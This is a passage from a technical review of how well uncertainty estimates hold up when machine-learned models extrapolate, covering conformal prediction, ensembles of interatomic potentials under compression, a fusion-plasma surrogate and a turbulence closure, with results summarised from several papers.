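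This 90% is an average over possible calibration sets. Long-run coverage varies between sets of 99 cases, with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. The number of cases also limits the nominal level. A 99.9% interval would need the 100th-smallest of 99 scores, which doesn't exist, so the interval would have to be infinite. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) describes how to get a finite interval by fitting a tail distribution to the scores, but the interval's coverage then depends on assumptions about that tail.

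Other scores allow the width to vary between inputs. In conformalised quantile regression, the model predicts a lower and an upper bound for each input, and the score is how far the true value falls outside them. Step 4 then moves both bounds outwards by q, which is the same for every input. Analysts apply similar corrections to time-series forecasts and to the intervals that language models state.

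### Coverage when the errors grow

A new case from outside the calibration range is not exchangeable with the calibration cases, because its input alone identifies it as the new one. Coverage can still hold if the errors stay similar. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that scores may have nearly the same distribution even when the inputs are very different.

Usually, though, errors grow with distance. If they are normally distributed around zero, a 90% interval extends 1.645 standard deviations either way. If the errors then triple in size and the width stays fixed, the interval extends only 0.55 of the new standard deviation and contains 42% of the true values:

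| Size of errors relative to the calibration data | Coverage of a fixed 90% interval |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 1.5 | 73% |
| 2 | 59% |
| 3 | 42% |
| 10 | 13% |

A systematic error can be worse. If the errors keep their original spread but all shift by three standard deviations, coverage falls to 9%.

Angelopoulos and colleagues also prove a lower limit on coverage for data that are not exchangeable:

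coverage ≥ 1 − α − Σ wᵢdᵢ

Here wᵢ is the weight of calibration case i, which is 1/(n+1) in the ordinary method. The distance dᵢ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much the joint distribution of the data would change if case i and the new case swapped places. If new cases always come from outside the calibration range, every dᵢ is 1, and the lower limit on coverage for 99 cases is 0.90 − 0.99 = −0.09, so there is no useful coverage guarantee.

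### Soft tissue beyond its largest training strain

Bahmani (2026), in *Conformal Quantile Regression for Neural Probabilistic Constitutive Modeling*, applied the quantile version to models that predict the stress in soft tissue from its deformation. Tissue varies from person to person, so the same deformation can produce a range of stresses. Bahmani trained one network for the lower bound of this range and one for the upper, using a loss that penalises errors in one direction more heavily. For a bound that should lie above 95% of stresses, for example, the loss penalises a prediction that is too low 19 times as heavily as one that is too high by the same amount. The networks' weights can't be negative, which helps keep the predicted stresses physically possible.

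Exchangeability was a concern even inside the training range, because a laboratory measures stress repeatedly while stretching one sample, so the points on a curve are strongly correlated. Bahmani therefore treated each whole curve as one calibration case and scored it by its worst miss. This gave larger corrections than pooling the individual points, but left few cases. One test inside the training range used eight calibration curves, one too few for a 90% guarantee, which would require the ninth-smallest score. Using the largest of the eight scores guarantees coverage of 8/9, or about 89%.

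For the extrapolation test, Bahmani generated data from a published model of the human arterial wall, which contains collagen fibres and stiffens steeply as it stretches. The average parameters came from experiments. Bahmani varied three of them randomly and used twenty draws to generate curves for stretching along two directions. The test curves continued past the largest strain in the training and calibration data, so distance here means strain beyond that maximum.

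At moderately higher strains, the predictions followed the true response closely and the intervals looked reasonable. At very large strains, the intervals became narrower than the spread of the data. Bahmani shows this in plots without coverage figures, so it is unclear how far coverage fell short.

The conformal correction could do little to prevent the narrowing because it is a fixed amount of stress, calculated from strains in the calibration range. In one of the two directions, it was negligible compared with the stress itself. At very large strains, the width therefore depended mainly on how the two networks extrapolated their bounds. The networks use a smooth variant of the ReLU, so the functions they learn eventually grow linearly with the measures of strain. The arterial model contains an exponential term, so the real differences between samples would grow much faster. This probably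 explains part of the narrowing. Bahmani also notes that the intervals mainly represent aleatoric uncertainty, here the variation between samples, and do not explicitly allow for errors in the model.

Another test used real measurements from a pig's heart valve, stretched in two directions at once. Bahmani trained and calibrated on four ratios between the two loads and tested on a fifth. At a nominal level of 94%, the intervals contained most of the measurements for the unseen ratio. This is encouraging, but the test covered a new combination of loads, not much larger strains.

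### Weighting the calibration cases

If the new inputs are distributed differently but still overlap with the old ones, a correction can restore the guarantee. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, assume that the relationship between input and outcome is unchanged and only the mix of inputs differs. They weight each calibration case by

w(x) = density of x among test inputs / density of x among training inputs

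A calibration case counts double if it comes from a region twice as common in the test data as in the calibration data. For a new input x, calibration score i receives probability w(xᵢ)/(Σw(xⱼ) + w(x)), where w is the weight and the sum runs over the calibration cases. The remaining probability, w(x)/(Σw(xⱼ) + w(x)), is assigned to a score of infinity, which stands in for the new case's unknown error. The half-width is the smallest score at which the accumulated probability reaches 1 − α. It grows if inputs with large errors are more common in the test data than in the calibration data.

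Tibshirani and colleagues tested this on 1,503 measurements of noise from NASA airfoils. In each of 5,000 random splits, they fitted a linear model to a quarter of the data, calibrated on another quarter and tested on the rest. They then resampled the test set to favour low values of one input and high values of another:

| Test set and method | Average coverage of 90% intervals |
|---|---|
| Original mix, no weights | 90.2% |
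| Shifted mix, no weights | 82.2% |
| Shifted mix, true weights | 90.8% |
| Shifted mix, estimated weights | 91.0% |

The shifted test cases all came from the original measurements, so the two mixes overlapped by construction. Even so, the correction made coverage vary more from split to split, because a few heavily weighted cases determined much of the result. The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², is a common measure of this concentration. If 90 of 99 calibration cases have a weight of 0.1 and the other nine have a weight of 10, the effective sample size is about 11.

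If a new case had a weight of 10, 9.2% of the probability would then be at infinity, just low enough for a finite 90% interval. The interval's half-width would be at least the largest error among the nine heavily weighted cases. With a weight above 11, more than 10% would be at infinity, and the interval would be infinitely wide. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) shows that a few extreme weights need not ruin the method. For 90% intervals, the paper's bounds depend on the overall size of the shift and on the average weight among the 10% of the test population with the largest weights.

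In practice, analysts have to estimate the weights, usually by training a classifier to tell training inputs from test inputs. The exact guarantee then no longer applies. One of the classifiers in the airfoil experiment sometimes gave an input a 100% probability of coming from the test set, which implied an infinite weight, so Tibshirani and colleagues limited its probabilities to between 1% and 99%.

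For a strain that never occurs in the calibration data, the training density is zero and the ratio is undefined. No other choice of weights solves this. Two materials can have stress curves that agree up to the largest calibration strain and then separate. Both can produce the same calibration data, so any method would give them the same interval beyond that strain. If the curves separate far enough, a finite interval can't contain both. A guaranteed finite interval therefore needs a further assumption, such as a limit on how quickly stress can rise.

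*KMM-CP* (Laghuvarapu, Deb and Sun, 2026) handles poor overlap between calibration and test data by withholding some intervals. It weights the calibration inputs so that they resemble the test inputs, caps each weight, and drops test cases that have too little support in the calibration data. On molecular property prediction tasks, it reduced the gap between actual and nominal coverage by more than half compared with existing methods. In the version that drops cases, the coverage result applies only to the remaining cases. An engineer could use this version to identify strains that need new measurements, but would get no interval for those strains.

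### Calibrating on the outermost data

Another option is to calibrate on cases that are a small extrapolation. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026), which fits formulas for predicting the loss of language models, recommends calibration cases that lie along the axis of extrapolation. Its intervals multiply the prediction by a factor instead of adding a fixed amount, so they widen in absolute terms as the predicted value grows.

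The slightly bent curve from the earlier sections, y = x + 0.02x² with noise of standard deviation 1, shows roughly how much calibrating beyond the fitted range helps. Suppose a straight line is fitted to x = 0 to 7, with so many measurements that its own uncertainty is negligible. Calibration inside that range gives a 90% interval of about ±1.65, which contains 48% of new values at x = 13. Calibration at x = 8, 9 and 10 widens the interval to about ±1.9 and raises coverage at x = 13 to 57%. At x = 20, where the line is off by 5.3, both intervals miss almost every value. The errors grow across the outer calibration points, but a single width averages over that growth instead of extrapolating it.

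### Probability boxes that widen with distance

Chen and Ferson (2026) do continue it in *Conformalised Imprecise Inference for Robust Extrapolation Under Limited Data*. Their method returns a probability box, a pair of curves that bound an unknown probability distribution. For instance, a box might give a range of 0.3 to 0.6 for the probability that the stress stays below 50 kilopascals. The area between the curves, called the breadth, measures epistemic uncertainty.

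The method works with any predictive model. It scores each input by its Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far the input lies from the training average, adjusted for the spread of each variable and the correlations between them. Chen and Ferson choose calibration cases across the range of distances, with extra cases near the edge, and measure the discrepancy between prediction and observation for each. They fit a lower and an upper polynomial that enclose these discrepancies as a function of distance. The allowed discrepancy is midway between the two polynomials up to the largest training distance and follows the upper one beyond it. The final box contains every distribution within that discrepancy of the original prediction.

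This replaces exchangeability with an assumption about how errors grow. All the calibration cases come from the available data, so the upper polynomial is itself extrapolated beyond them. If errors suddenly grow faster, for example because a material starts to tear, the box can be too narrow. The method also assumes that one distance score is enough, although stretching a tissue along its fibres and across them could produce very different errors at the same score.

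In a first demonstration, Chen and Ferson trained on 40 noisy points from the curve y = x³ between −4 and 4 and predicted from −8 to 8. The box enclosed the observations across the whole range, even though the true values reach 512 at the end, compared with 64 at the edge of the training data. They then divided eight standard datasets by distance score and compared the boxes with a single network that predicts a mean and a variance. The table shows results with half of the training data. Breadth is in multiples of the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the outcome:

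| Dataset | Box breadth inside | Box breadth outside | Box coverage outside | Single-network coverage outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston housing | 1.45 | 2.30 | 100% | 15% |
| Concrete | 2.49 | 13.02 | 100% | 62% |
| Energy | 3.32 | 6.41 | 100% | 62% |
| Kin8nm (robot arm) | 4.05 | 4.39 | 100% | 86% |
| Naval propulsion | 234.64 | 241.62 | 100% | 50% |
| Power plant | 65.36 | 74.95 | 100% | 73% |
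| Wine | 3.39 | 8.63 | 100% | 45% |
| Yacht | 0.69 | 1.19 | 100% | 46% |

The boxes were wider outside the training data on all eight datasets, from 3% wider for naval propulsion to about five times as wide for concrete, and coverage was complete everywhere. But most of them are too wide to be useful. Always giving the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile, whatever the inputs, would contain 90% of outcomes overall with a breadth of 1. Only the yacht boxes inside the training data were narrower than that. The naval propulsion boxes were more than 230 times as wide as that range even on familiar inputs.

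Even without the extra widening, a Bayesian neural network whose sampled predictions were combined into a single distribution covered between 94% and 100% of the outside cases on seven datasets and 89% on the yacht data. Chen and Ferson don't report the width of that network's intervals, so it isn't clear how much wider intervals had to be to gain the last few percentage points of coverage.

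## Simulated carbon under compression beyond the training range

Chen and Ferson's probability boxes widen outside the data because the method takes distance from the data as an input. In materials simulation, researchers more often use an ensemble of models and expect its members to disagree more as the atoms move into unfamiliar arrangements. Carbon crystals allow a direct test of that expectation because a slower, more accurate calculation can supply the right answer at almost any compression.

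### What an interatomic potential predicts

An interatomic potential calculates the energy of a set of atoms from their positions. The slope of the energy with respect to each atom's position gives the force on that atom, and a simulation uses these forces to move the atoms in small steps. Density functional theory (DFT), a quantum-mechanical method, gives good energies and forces but is too slow for large systems or long simulations. Developers fit machine-learned interatomic potentials to DFT results so that they can reproduce those results orders of magnitude faster.

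Many of these potentials calculate the total energy by adding up a contribution from each atom, which depends on its neighbours within a few ångströms (Å, a tenth of a nanometre). A list of numbers called a descriptor summarises the distances and angles to those neighbours, and a neural network turns the descriptor into the atom's energy contribution. Unless the developers add a repulsion term by hand, the network has to learn from examples that atoms repel each other at short range.

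Developers check a potential against held-out DFT results. Users then apply it to problems for which DFT would take too much computation, so they usually have no true values to compare with. Running a handful of potentials takes far less, so the spread of an ensemble's predictions has become a common stand-in for the error, but it works only if the members disagree where they are wrong.

### Four ways to make a hundred networks disagree

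Kurniawan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials*, tested this with four ensembles of 100 networks each. The dataset contained 4,788 configurations of diamond, graphite and one- or two-layer graphene. Most were snapshots from DFT simulations at 300 to 900 K, and some were sheets of graphene stretched or compressed by up to 3%. Every network had three hidden layers of 128 units with tanh activation, which levels off at −1 and 1.

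Each network in the bootstrap ensemble trains on configurations drawn at random with replacement, so some appear several times and about a third don't appear at all. The networks in the random-initialisation ensemble all train on the same data but start from different weights, so training reaches different solutions that fit about equally well.

The other two ensembles need only one training run. For the snapshot ensemble, Kurniawan and colleagues waited until the loss had levelled off, then saved the network every 100 passes through the data. The random choice of training batches still shifts the weights at that stage. For the dropout ensemble, they switched off a different random 10% of the trained network's units for each member. For all four ensembles, they used the standard deviation of the 100 predictions as the stated uncertainty, without recalibrating it.

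### Errors and spread inside the training range

On the 444 held-out configurations, the four ensembles had similar root-mean-square errors, all within the expected accuracy of DFT itself:

| Ensemble | Energy error (meV per atom) | Force error (meV/Å) |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | 9.2 | 3.4 |
| Dropout | 6.3 | 5.6 |
| Random initialisation | 6.2 | 4.9 |
| Snapshot | 7.2 | 5.5 |

The bootstrap's spread tracked its errors best, while for the other methods, spread and error were generally only weakly correlated. However, the bootstrap's spread was often too small, particularly for forces. Kurniawan and colleagues suspect this is because neighbouring snapshots of a simulation are nearly alike, so leaving some out changes little. The dropout ensemble's average spread matched or exceeded its average error.

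Weak correlations also occur with far more data. In *Knowing when to trust machine-learned interatomic potentials*, Mehdi, Cho and Isayev (2026) tested a four-model ensemble on 3.76 million held-out molecules and found a rank correlation of 0.23 between the ensemble's spread and its energy error. A small classifier using a single potential's internal features classified predictions as reliable or unreliable with 72% accuracy. Splitting the predictions at the ensemble's median spread gave 58% accuracy, slightly worse than calling every prediction reliable.

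### Diamond, graphene and graphite at other lattice constants

To test extrapolation, Kurniawan and colleagues calculated each crystal's energy at absolute zero while changing its lattice constant, the length of its repeating unit. They measured distance from the familiar region as the percentage change in this length. They first varied the constant by up to 10% in either direction; a 10% decrease reduces diamond's volume by 27%.

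For graphene and graphite, the DFT energies near equilibrium lay inside the band of one standard deviation. At larger compression or stretching, the predictions drifted away from the DFT energies, and in many cases the band did not widen fast enough to cover the error. For diamond, most of the DFT energies lay outside the band. When the crystal was stretched, the predicted energy levelled off instead of rising, and the band stayed narrow. About a third of true values should fall outside a band of one standard deviation, but many more did here. The paper plots these results but gives no coverage figures.

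Diamond made up 843 of the 4,788 configurations, so the material was familiar. However, in a projection onto the two directions that explain 98% of the descriptors' variance, the atomic environments along the diamond curve hardly overlapped with any in the training data. The strongly compressed graphene and graphite environments also lay outside the training clusters.

The tests changed the lattice constant by up to 20% for graphene and graphite. Just outside the training range, the spread rose modestly, and more slowly than the error. Further out, the spread levelled off or fell while the error kept growing. All four ensembles showed this pattern for all three materials.

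This is worse than the straight line in the first section, whose uncertainty band was too narrow but always widest where the error was largest. A user who stops a simulation whenever the ensemble spread exceeds a threshold could stop at moderate compression but continue at extreme compression, where the energies are less accurate.

### Dropout rates and saturated units

An obvious remedy is to force more disagreement by raising the dropout rate. When Kurniawan and colleagues did this for diamond, the uncertainty band widened, mainly for the stretched crystal, and the predicted energy there began to rise as it should. Under compression, the error and the spread changed little. At a rate of 80%, the network could no longer learn the relevant features and predicted an almost flat curve with little spread. The researchers consider the better energies under stretching incidental. They recommend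 tuning dropout only to reduce overconfidence and note that there is no general rule for choosing the rate.

The tanh function might explain why the spread falls. A unit whose output is already close to 1 hardly responds to a larger input. If every unit in the last hidden layer is saturated, the predicted energy stays constant as the atoms move closer together, while the true energy of the crystal keeps rising. Two tiny networks that output tanh(x) and tanh(1.5x) differ by 0.17 at x = 0.5 but by less than 0.005 at x = 3. If their output weights differed, the gap would settle at a constant value instead of disappearing. The predictions of ReLU networks, by contrast, keep diverging in proportion to the distance from the training data.

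Kurniawan and colleagues checked the last-layer outputs of the bootstrap ensemble for graphene. At a lattice constant of 2.0 Å, about 19% below equilibrium, the outputs were close to −1 or 1 and the spread was low. At 2.3 Å, the outputs were more dispersed and the spread was relatively high. Both results fit the explanation that saturated outputs lower the spread. But the outputs were also saturated near equilibrium, where the network was inside its training range and accurate. Saturation is therefore not specific to extreme compression, and the researchers conclude that it can't fully explain the drop in spread.

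The researchers also trained SchNet, a graph neural network that learns its own description of each atom's surroundings, on the same carbon data until its errors inside the training range were comparable. SchNet's standard activation function has no upper limit, yet the model was still overconfident when extrapolating, and in some cases its spread also levelled off or fell. Saturated tanh units may contribute to the problem in the first network, but they can't be the only cause.

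### Errors that every member shares

All members of an ensemble here have the same architecture and are trained on the same DFT results, or on resampled versions of them. They differ only in random details of training, so their spread measures how much those details matter. Just outside the data, the details matter a good deal because many continuations fit the data equally well. Much further out, the prediction probably depends mostly on how this type of network extrapolates, which is the same for every member. None of the 100 training sets contained the steep repulsion of strongly compressed carbon, so there is little reason for any member to predict it. Kurniawan and colleagues similarly suggest that the members may lack the information to disagree meaningfully, but they don't consider the question settled.

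Kermode (2026), in *Jackknife-conformal uncertainty for linear ACE potentials*, found a shared error of this kind in silicon. The potentials are linear in their coefficients, so one can calculate exactly how much the fit changes when any one training configuration is left out. Multiplying these changes by a factor based on held-out errors gives the uncertainty.

Every training configuration with a defect was a snapshot from a hot simulation, but the test used relaxed defects without thermal motion. Leaving out one hot snapshot keeps all the others, so refitting barely changes the bias. For one type of interstitial, an extra atom squeezed into the crystal, the more accurate of two models predicted a formation energy of 3.31 eV, compared with 3.91 eV from DFT. Both models' 95% intervals missed all three interstitial energies. Diamond's training configurations were also snapshots at 300 K or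 more, so a similar gap may have contributed to its poor energy curve.

Kermode then estimated the bias from the training data by relating the errors on defect configurations to the strength of their thermal forces and extrapolating to zero. Adding the estimate to the uncertainty brought coverage close to the nominal level. But Kermode devised this correction after seeing the results, and it works only for a bias that someone has thought to look for.

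The uncorrected method did well on some new structures. Kermode removed all cracks and screw dislocations (a type of line defect) from the training data, refitted both models and tested them on 6,056 atoms from the removed structures. The 90% regions for the forces contained 93% of the true values for the larger model and 86% for the smaller one, although the smaller model's coverage dropped to 77% on dislocations. The training data still included free surfaces, which resemble crack faces, so this was probably a milder extrapolation than extreme compression.

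### General-purpose potentials under pressure

The carbon networks were small and had fewer than 5,000 training configurations. General-purpose potentials learn from up to hundreds of millions of DFT calculations and cover most of the periodic table. Loew, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Machine Learning Potentials under Pressure*, tested eight of them on crystals at up to 150 gigapascals (GPa), about 1.5 million atmospheres. They also gave two of the potentials further training on compressed crystals. These are some of the average energy errors, in meV per atom:

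| Potential | 0 GPa | 50 GPa | 100 GPa | 150 GPa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M3GNet | 34 | 117 | 254 | 347 |
| MACE-MPA-0 | 7 | 41 | 84 | 164 |
| MatterSim-v1 | 11 | 41 | 61 | 77 |
| eSEN-30M-OAM | 4 | 17 | 29 | 42 |
| eSEN after further training | 25 | 23 | 26 | 32 |

Not all of the growth in error comes from extrapolation. MatterSim's error grew sevenfold even though its training data included simulations at up to 1,000 GPa. Apart from M3GNet, which was poor throughout, the potentials without further training increasingly underestimated the energy as pressure rose, so an ensemble of them would share part of that error.

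The benchmark in *Pressure-transferable universal machine-learning potentials* (De Breuck, da Silva and colleagues, 2026) used newer DFT settings and found larger differences when comparing the enthalpies (energy plus pressure times volume) predicted by five published potentials. Their average errors were all between 56 and 68 meV per atom at 25 GPa, but ranged from 381 to 4,976 meV per atom at 150 GPa. In two of the potentials, the repulsion between atoms was so weak that many crystals collapsed. Another predicted nearly correct volumes but wrong energies.

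De Breuck and colleagues also trained two versions of their own potential, Tuga-FF, which differed only in the data for the final stage of training. The two were equally accurate at ambient pressure. At 150 GPa, the error was 21 meV per atom for the version whose final-stage data included compressed crystals and 69 meV per atom for the other.

Neither benchmark tested uncertainty estimates, but the second suggests that different architectures can disagree strongly under pressure even if copies of one architecture don't. The five potentials' average errors at 150 GPa differed by up to a factor of thirteen, so their predictions must have differed widely for many crystals, and the spread of an ensemble of all five would have been some warning of error. That spread could still have understated the error, because all five predicted volumes that were too low on average.

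### Ensembles of different potentials

In *Heterogeneous Ensemble Enables a Universal Uncertainty Metric for Atomistic Foundation Models*, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2025) built such an ensemble from eleven published general-purpose potentials, giving the more accurate ones more weight. On a test set of more than a million configurations, the rank correlation between disagreement among the potentials and force error was 0.87. On other collections, it was highest for metals and alloys (0.92) and lower for inorganic compounds (0.88) and a mixed group that included carbon (0.82).

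The cases most relevant to compression are 113 tungsten configurations that lie outside the usual training data, mostly with atoms pushed extremely close together. Most had large disagreement and large errors. Across the tungsten data, disagreement stayed roughly proportional to error over seven orders of magnitude, without the decline seen in the carbon networks. Part of this relationship may only reflect the difference between ordinary and extreme structures. Among the collections that Liu and colleagues tested, only carbon had high errors even in the configurations with the least disagreement.

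### Distance from the training structures

A potential can also measure how unfamiliar a structure is without comparing predictions. *A latent-space extrapolation grade built into graph atomic cluster expansion foundation potentials* (Lysogorskiy, Bochkarev and Drautz, 2026) adds such a measure to GRACE, a family of general-purpose potentials. The method groups each element's training atoms into clusters by their internal features. A new atom's grade is its Mahalanobis distance from the nearest cluster, divided by a cutoff near the upper end of the training distances. A grade above 1 marks the atom as unfamiliar. Calculating the grade increases the computation in a simulation by at most a few per cent.

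The developers compressed and stretched crystals of six elements, not including carbon, and the grade rose above 1 in both directions for all six. An earlier version failed on stretching. As neighbouring atoms moved out of range, the features shrank towards zero, which lies inside the region spanned by the training data, so nearly isolated atoms were scored as familiar. Adding the overall size of the features as a separate input fixed this.

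An ensemble of three GRACE potentials also detected compression and stretching in all six elements. But detection only required its spread to reach ten times the normal level somewhere in each range, so a spread that rose and then fell would have passed. The ensemble ranked force errors better than the grade did on data from outside the training distribution (a correlation of 0.85, against 0.62 for the better version of the grade), but it needs three models.

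The grade also rose with new chemistry. Lysogorskiy and colleagues trained a potential on molybdenum–tungsten alloys with at most 25% tungsten, and both the grade and the errors increased towards pure tungsten. In a larger test, they applied a general-purpose potential to a dataset it had not been trained on. The grade, averaged over neighbouring atoms, marked 29% of atoms as unfamiliar. The average force error was 8.4 eV/Å for these atoms and 0.12 eV/Å for the rest. Training a potential on that dataset as well reduced the unfamiliar share to 3%.

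Unlike an ensemble's spread, the grade isn't in units of energy or force. To convert it into an error band, a user needs reference errors from their own application, and a scale learned for another application may not transfer. Schmid, Setzer and Scheurer (2026), in *Towards Out-of-Distribution Uncertainty Quantification for Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials via Pre-Training*, trained three add-on estimators, one based on distance, on large datasets of crystals. They tested the estimators on seven datasets of adsorption energies, which describe how strongly molecules bind to surfaces.

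On familiar crystals, the gap between stated and observed frequencies was at most 0.11, on a scale where 0.5 is the worst. On the adsorption data, the gap averaged more than 0.35 for some estimators. The distance-based estimator's correlation with error was negative on one to three of the seven datasets, depending on the potential and the training data, so larger stated uncertainty went with smaller errors on those datasets. Further training on examples from the most difficult datasets made the correlations positive.

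## Fusion and turbulence models applied to a new machine or a new geometry

Engineers often have to use years of measurements from one machine to predict how a new one will behave, or use data from one shape of channel to predict the flow in another. These are bigger changes than compressing a crystal, which changes one quantity and leaves the material the same. For such predictions, engineers may use a surrogate, a fast learned model that approximates a slow physical simulation. In 2026, researchers tested the stated uncertainty of two surrogates, one for fusion plasmas and one for turbulent flow. The turbulence model also splits its uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts, so its results show how useful that split is outside the training data.

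### Plasma instability on Alcator C-Mod and SPARC

A tokamak holds hot plasma in a ring-shaped magnetic field. Stretching the plasma vertically improves performance but also makes the plasma prone to drifting up or down into the wall. The growth rate is a measure of how fast this drift accelerates. At 100 per second, a small displacement grows about 2.7-fold every 10 milliseconds. The physics code MEQ-FGE-L takes about three minutes to calculate the rate, far too long for a control system that has to react within tens of milliseconds.

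*Physics Attention Transformer Surrogate for Rapid Vertical Instability Growth Rate Prediction* (Kumar, Clauser and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network that reproduces the code's growth rates in 35 milliseconds. The data included 10,162 plasma states from experiments on Alcator C-Mod, an older tokamak, and 8,734 simulated states for SPARC, a newer machine that had not yet run. SPARC plasmas can have a height-to-width ratio of up to 2.35, compared with at most 1.82 in the C-Mod test data. The average error was 5.4 per second on held-out C-Mod states and 12.7 on SPARC states.

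To estimate uncertainty, the researchers trained five networks that differed only in their random seeds. They centred each interval on the average prediction and set its width from the standard deviation of the five predictions. Because five predictions give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, they took the multiplier for each interval from Student's t-distribution (2.13 for a 90% interval, instead of the usual 1.645).

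| Test cases | Coverage of 90% intervals | Coverage of 95% intervals | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-Mod | 89.2% | 94.1% | 0.031 |
| SPARC, all | 86.8% | 92.3% | 0.047 |
| SPARC, extreme | 81.4% | 88.7% | 0.089 |

The calibration error is the average gap, over many nominal levels, between the nominal level and the share of true values that the intervals contained. The extreme cases are plasmas with an elongation above 2.2 or unusually high pressure relative to the magnetic field. Intervals were wider for these cases but still contained too few of the true values. If the errors were roughly normal, the intervals needed to be about a quarter wider, based on either coverage figure in the last row.

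This shortfall is mild compared with that of the carbon networks, but the test was probably also easier. The ensemble in the table appears to have been trained on both machines, so the extreme cases may lie at the sparse edge of its training data rather than beyond it.

In a stricter test, Kumar and colleagues trained an ensemble of networks on C-Mod alone and predicted growth rates for SPARC states whose main parameters overlapped with C-Mod's. The average error was 18.7 per second, compared with 8.1 for networks trained on both machines, and the average spread was 24.3 instead of 7.6. Without SPARC training data, the spread was 3.2 times as large and the error 2.3 times as large, so the ensemble did not become more overconfident on average. Individual predictions could still have been overconfident, and the paper doesn't report coverage for this test. The researchers flagged a state as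 unfamiliar if its spread was more than twice the average on validation data. This flagged 67% of the SPARC states, so a third of the states from an unseen machine were not flagged.

Multiplying the growth rate by the time wall currents take to decay makes the machines more similar. That time is about 8 milliseconds in SPARC and about 15 in C-Mod. When the network predicted this product instead of the growth rate itself, its average error on SPARC fell from 12.7 to 8.9 per second.

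### Mahalanobis distance as a measure of unfamiliarity

To compare the spread with distance from the training data, Kumar and colleagues used the Mahalanobis distance, which the probability boxes and one of the interatomic potentials in earlier sections also relied on. For an input x, it is

D(x) = √[(x − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − m)]

where m is the average of the training inputs and S is their covariance matrix. Dividing by the covariance makes a step count for more in directions where the training data vary little. Suppose two inputs each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, so they usually rise and fall together. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are equally far from the average in ordinary terms. Their Mahalanobis distances are 2.1 and 8.9, because the second combination almost never occurs in the training data.

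The typical distance also rises with the number of inputs. With 16 normally distributed inputs, an ordinary training case has a distance of about 4, so a cutoff makes sense only relative to the distances of the training cases.

In the fusion tests, the rank correlation between the Mahalanobis distance and the ensemble's spread was 0.73. Errors were also larger where the spread was larger, averaging 3.1 per second in the quarter of cases with the smallest spread and 18.3 per second in the quarter with the largest. Some of this gap may only reflect differences between the C-Mod and SPARC cases.

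The ranking was not reliable enough for the surrogate to be the only safety system. When used as an alarm for growth rates above 100 per second, the surrogate missed 5.8% of the fast-growing SPARC cases. In 11% of those misses, the spread was less than 1.8 times the validation average. Adding a check that flagged spreads of at least 1.8 times that average would therefore still have missed about six in a thousand fast-growing cases.

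Distance also depends on the inputs used to calculate it. Kumar and colleagues used scalar parameters such as elongation and plasma current, and they caution that the resulting distance can miss differences that appear only in the two-dimensional fields the network also receives. This probably happened in the C-Mod-only test. The researchers chose SPARC states with familiar scalar parameters, so most would have had modest distances, but the ensemble's spread was still high.

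### A turbulence model on unfamiliar shapes

Simulating every eddy in a turbulent flow usually takes too much computation. Engineers instead solve equations for the average flow and add a closure, a rule for the average effect of the eddies. An important part of this effect is the anisotropy, or how unevenly the turbulent fluctuations are distributed between directions.

In *Bayesian Kolmogorov–Arnold networks for trustworthy Reynolds-stress closures* (2026), Eidi, Jigjid and colleagues trained a network to predict the anisotropy from local properties of the average flow. A Kolmogorov–Arnold network has a learned curve on each connection instead of a single weight, and researchers can plot these curves to see what the network has learned. In the Bayesian version, the coefficients that shape each curve have bell-shaped distributions.

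In the familiar test, the researchers trained the network on flow over hills of four slopes and tested it on a fifth slope within that range. For the unfamiliar test, they trained on hills and a flat plate, then tested on a channel that narrows and then widens and on a curved step. Neither shape occurs in the training data, but the test has no numerical measure of how far they are from it.

| Measure | New hill slope | New geometries |
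|---|---|---|
| Typical error | 0.046 | 0.116 |
| Average stated standard deviation | 0.042 | 0.040 |
| Calibration error | 0.072 | 0.319 |
| Ranking score (0 is best) | 0.115 | 0.665 |

The error grew 2.5-fold while the stated uncertainty hardly changed. The calibration errors in the table come from single runs; the averages over three runs were 0.061 and 0.255. If the errors were normally distributed with a standard deviation 2.9 times the stated one, roughly the ratio in the last column, the calibration error would be 0.29 and the 90% intervals would contain only about 43% of the true values.

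The ranking score uses the removal test from the first section and measures how much more error remains than if the predictions with the largest errors were removed first. Larger uncertainty usually meant larger error on the new hill slope, but this relationship was much weaker on the new geometries. The turbulence model failed the coverage test, failed the growth test on its total uncertainty, and did poorly on ranking, while the fusion ensemble failed only the coverage test.

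Eidi and colleagues also applied their method to the wakes behind wind turbines, where the network predicts a correction to a standard turbulence model. After training on one array of six turbines, it explained 87% and 85% of the variation in the main shear component for two arrays with different layouts. After training on a single turbine, which provides no examples of merging wakes, it explained only about 40% to 70% for the six-turbine arrays, with a calibration error of 0.11 to 0.14. These results aren't directly comparable with those in the table, but they suggest that a new arrangement of familiar physics is easier to predict than a flow with new physics.

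### How the turbulence model estimates each part

The network estimates the epistemic part by drawing 50 to 100 sets of curves from its distributions and calculating the variance of their predictions. A second output estimates the aleatoric part, the variance of the noise at each input. Training adjusts this output to minimise, for each training value,

log σ² + e²/σ²

where σ² is the stated noise variance and e is the prediction error. For a given error, the expression is smallest when σ² equals e². The output therefore learns the typical squared error for each kind of input, whatever its cause. If the network lacks an input that affects the turbulence, the resulting errors count as noise.

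To carry the aleatoric part of the uncertainty through the wind-farm flow simulation, Eidi and colleagues needed to know how errors at neighbouring points were related. In the training case, the errors stayed correlated over about 600 metres in one direction and 40 to 50 metres in the other two. Errors correlated over such distances probably come at least partly from missing physics rather than random scatter.

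Maps show that the epistemic part of the uncertainty increased on the new geometries and was concentrated where the flow differed most from the training flows. This barely changed the total because the epistemic part started so small. On the familiar hills it averaged about 0.0019, compared with a total standard deviation of 0.042. The epistemic and noise parts add as variances, so even a tenfold increase in the epistemic part would have widened the total by only about 10%. For the total to match the error of 0.116 at the same noise level, the epistemic part would have had to grow to about 0.108, or 57 times its original size.

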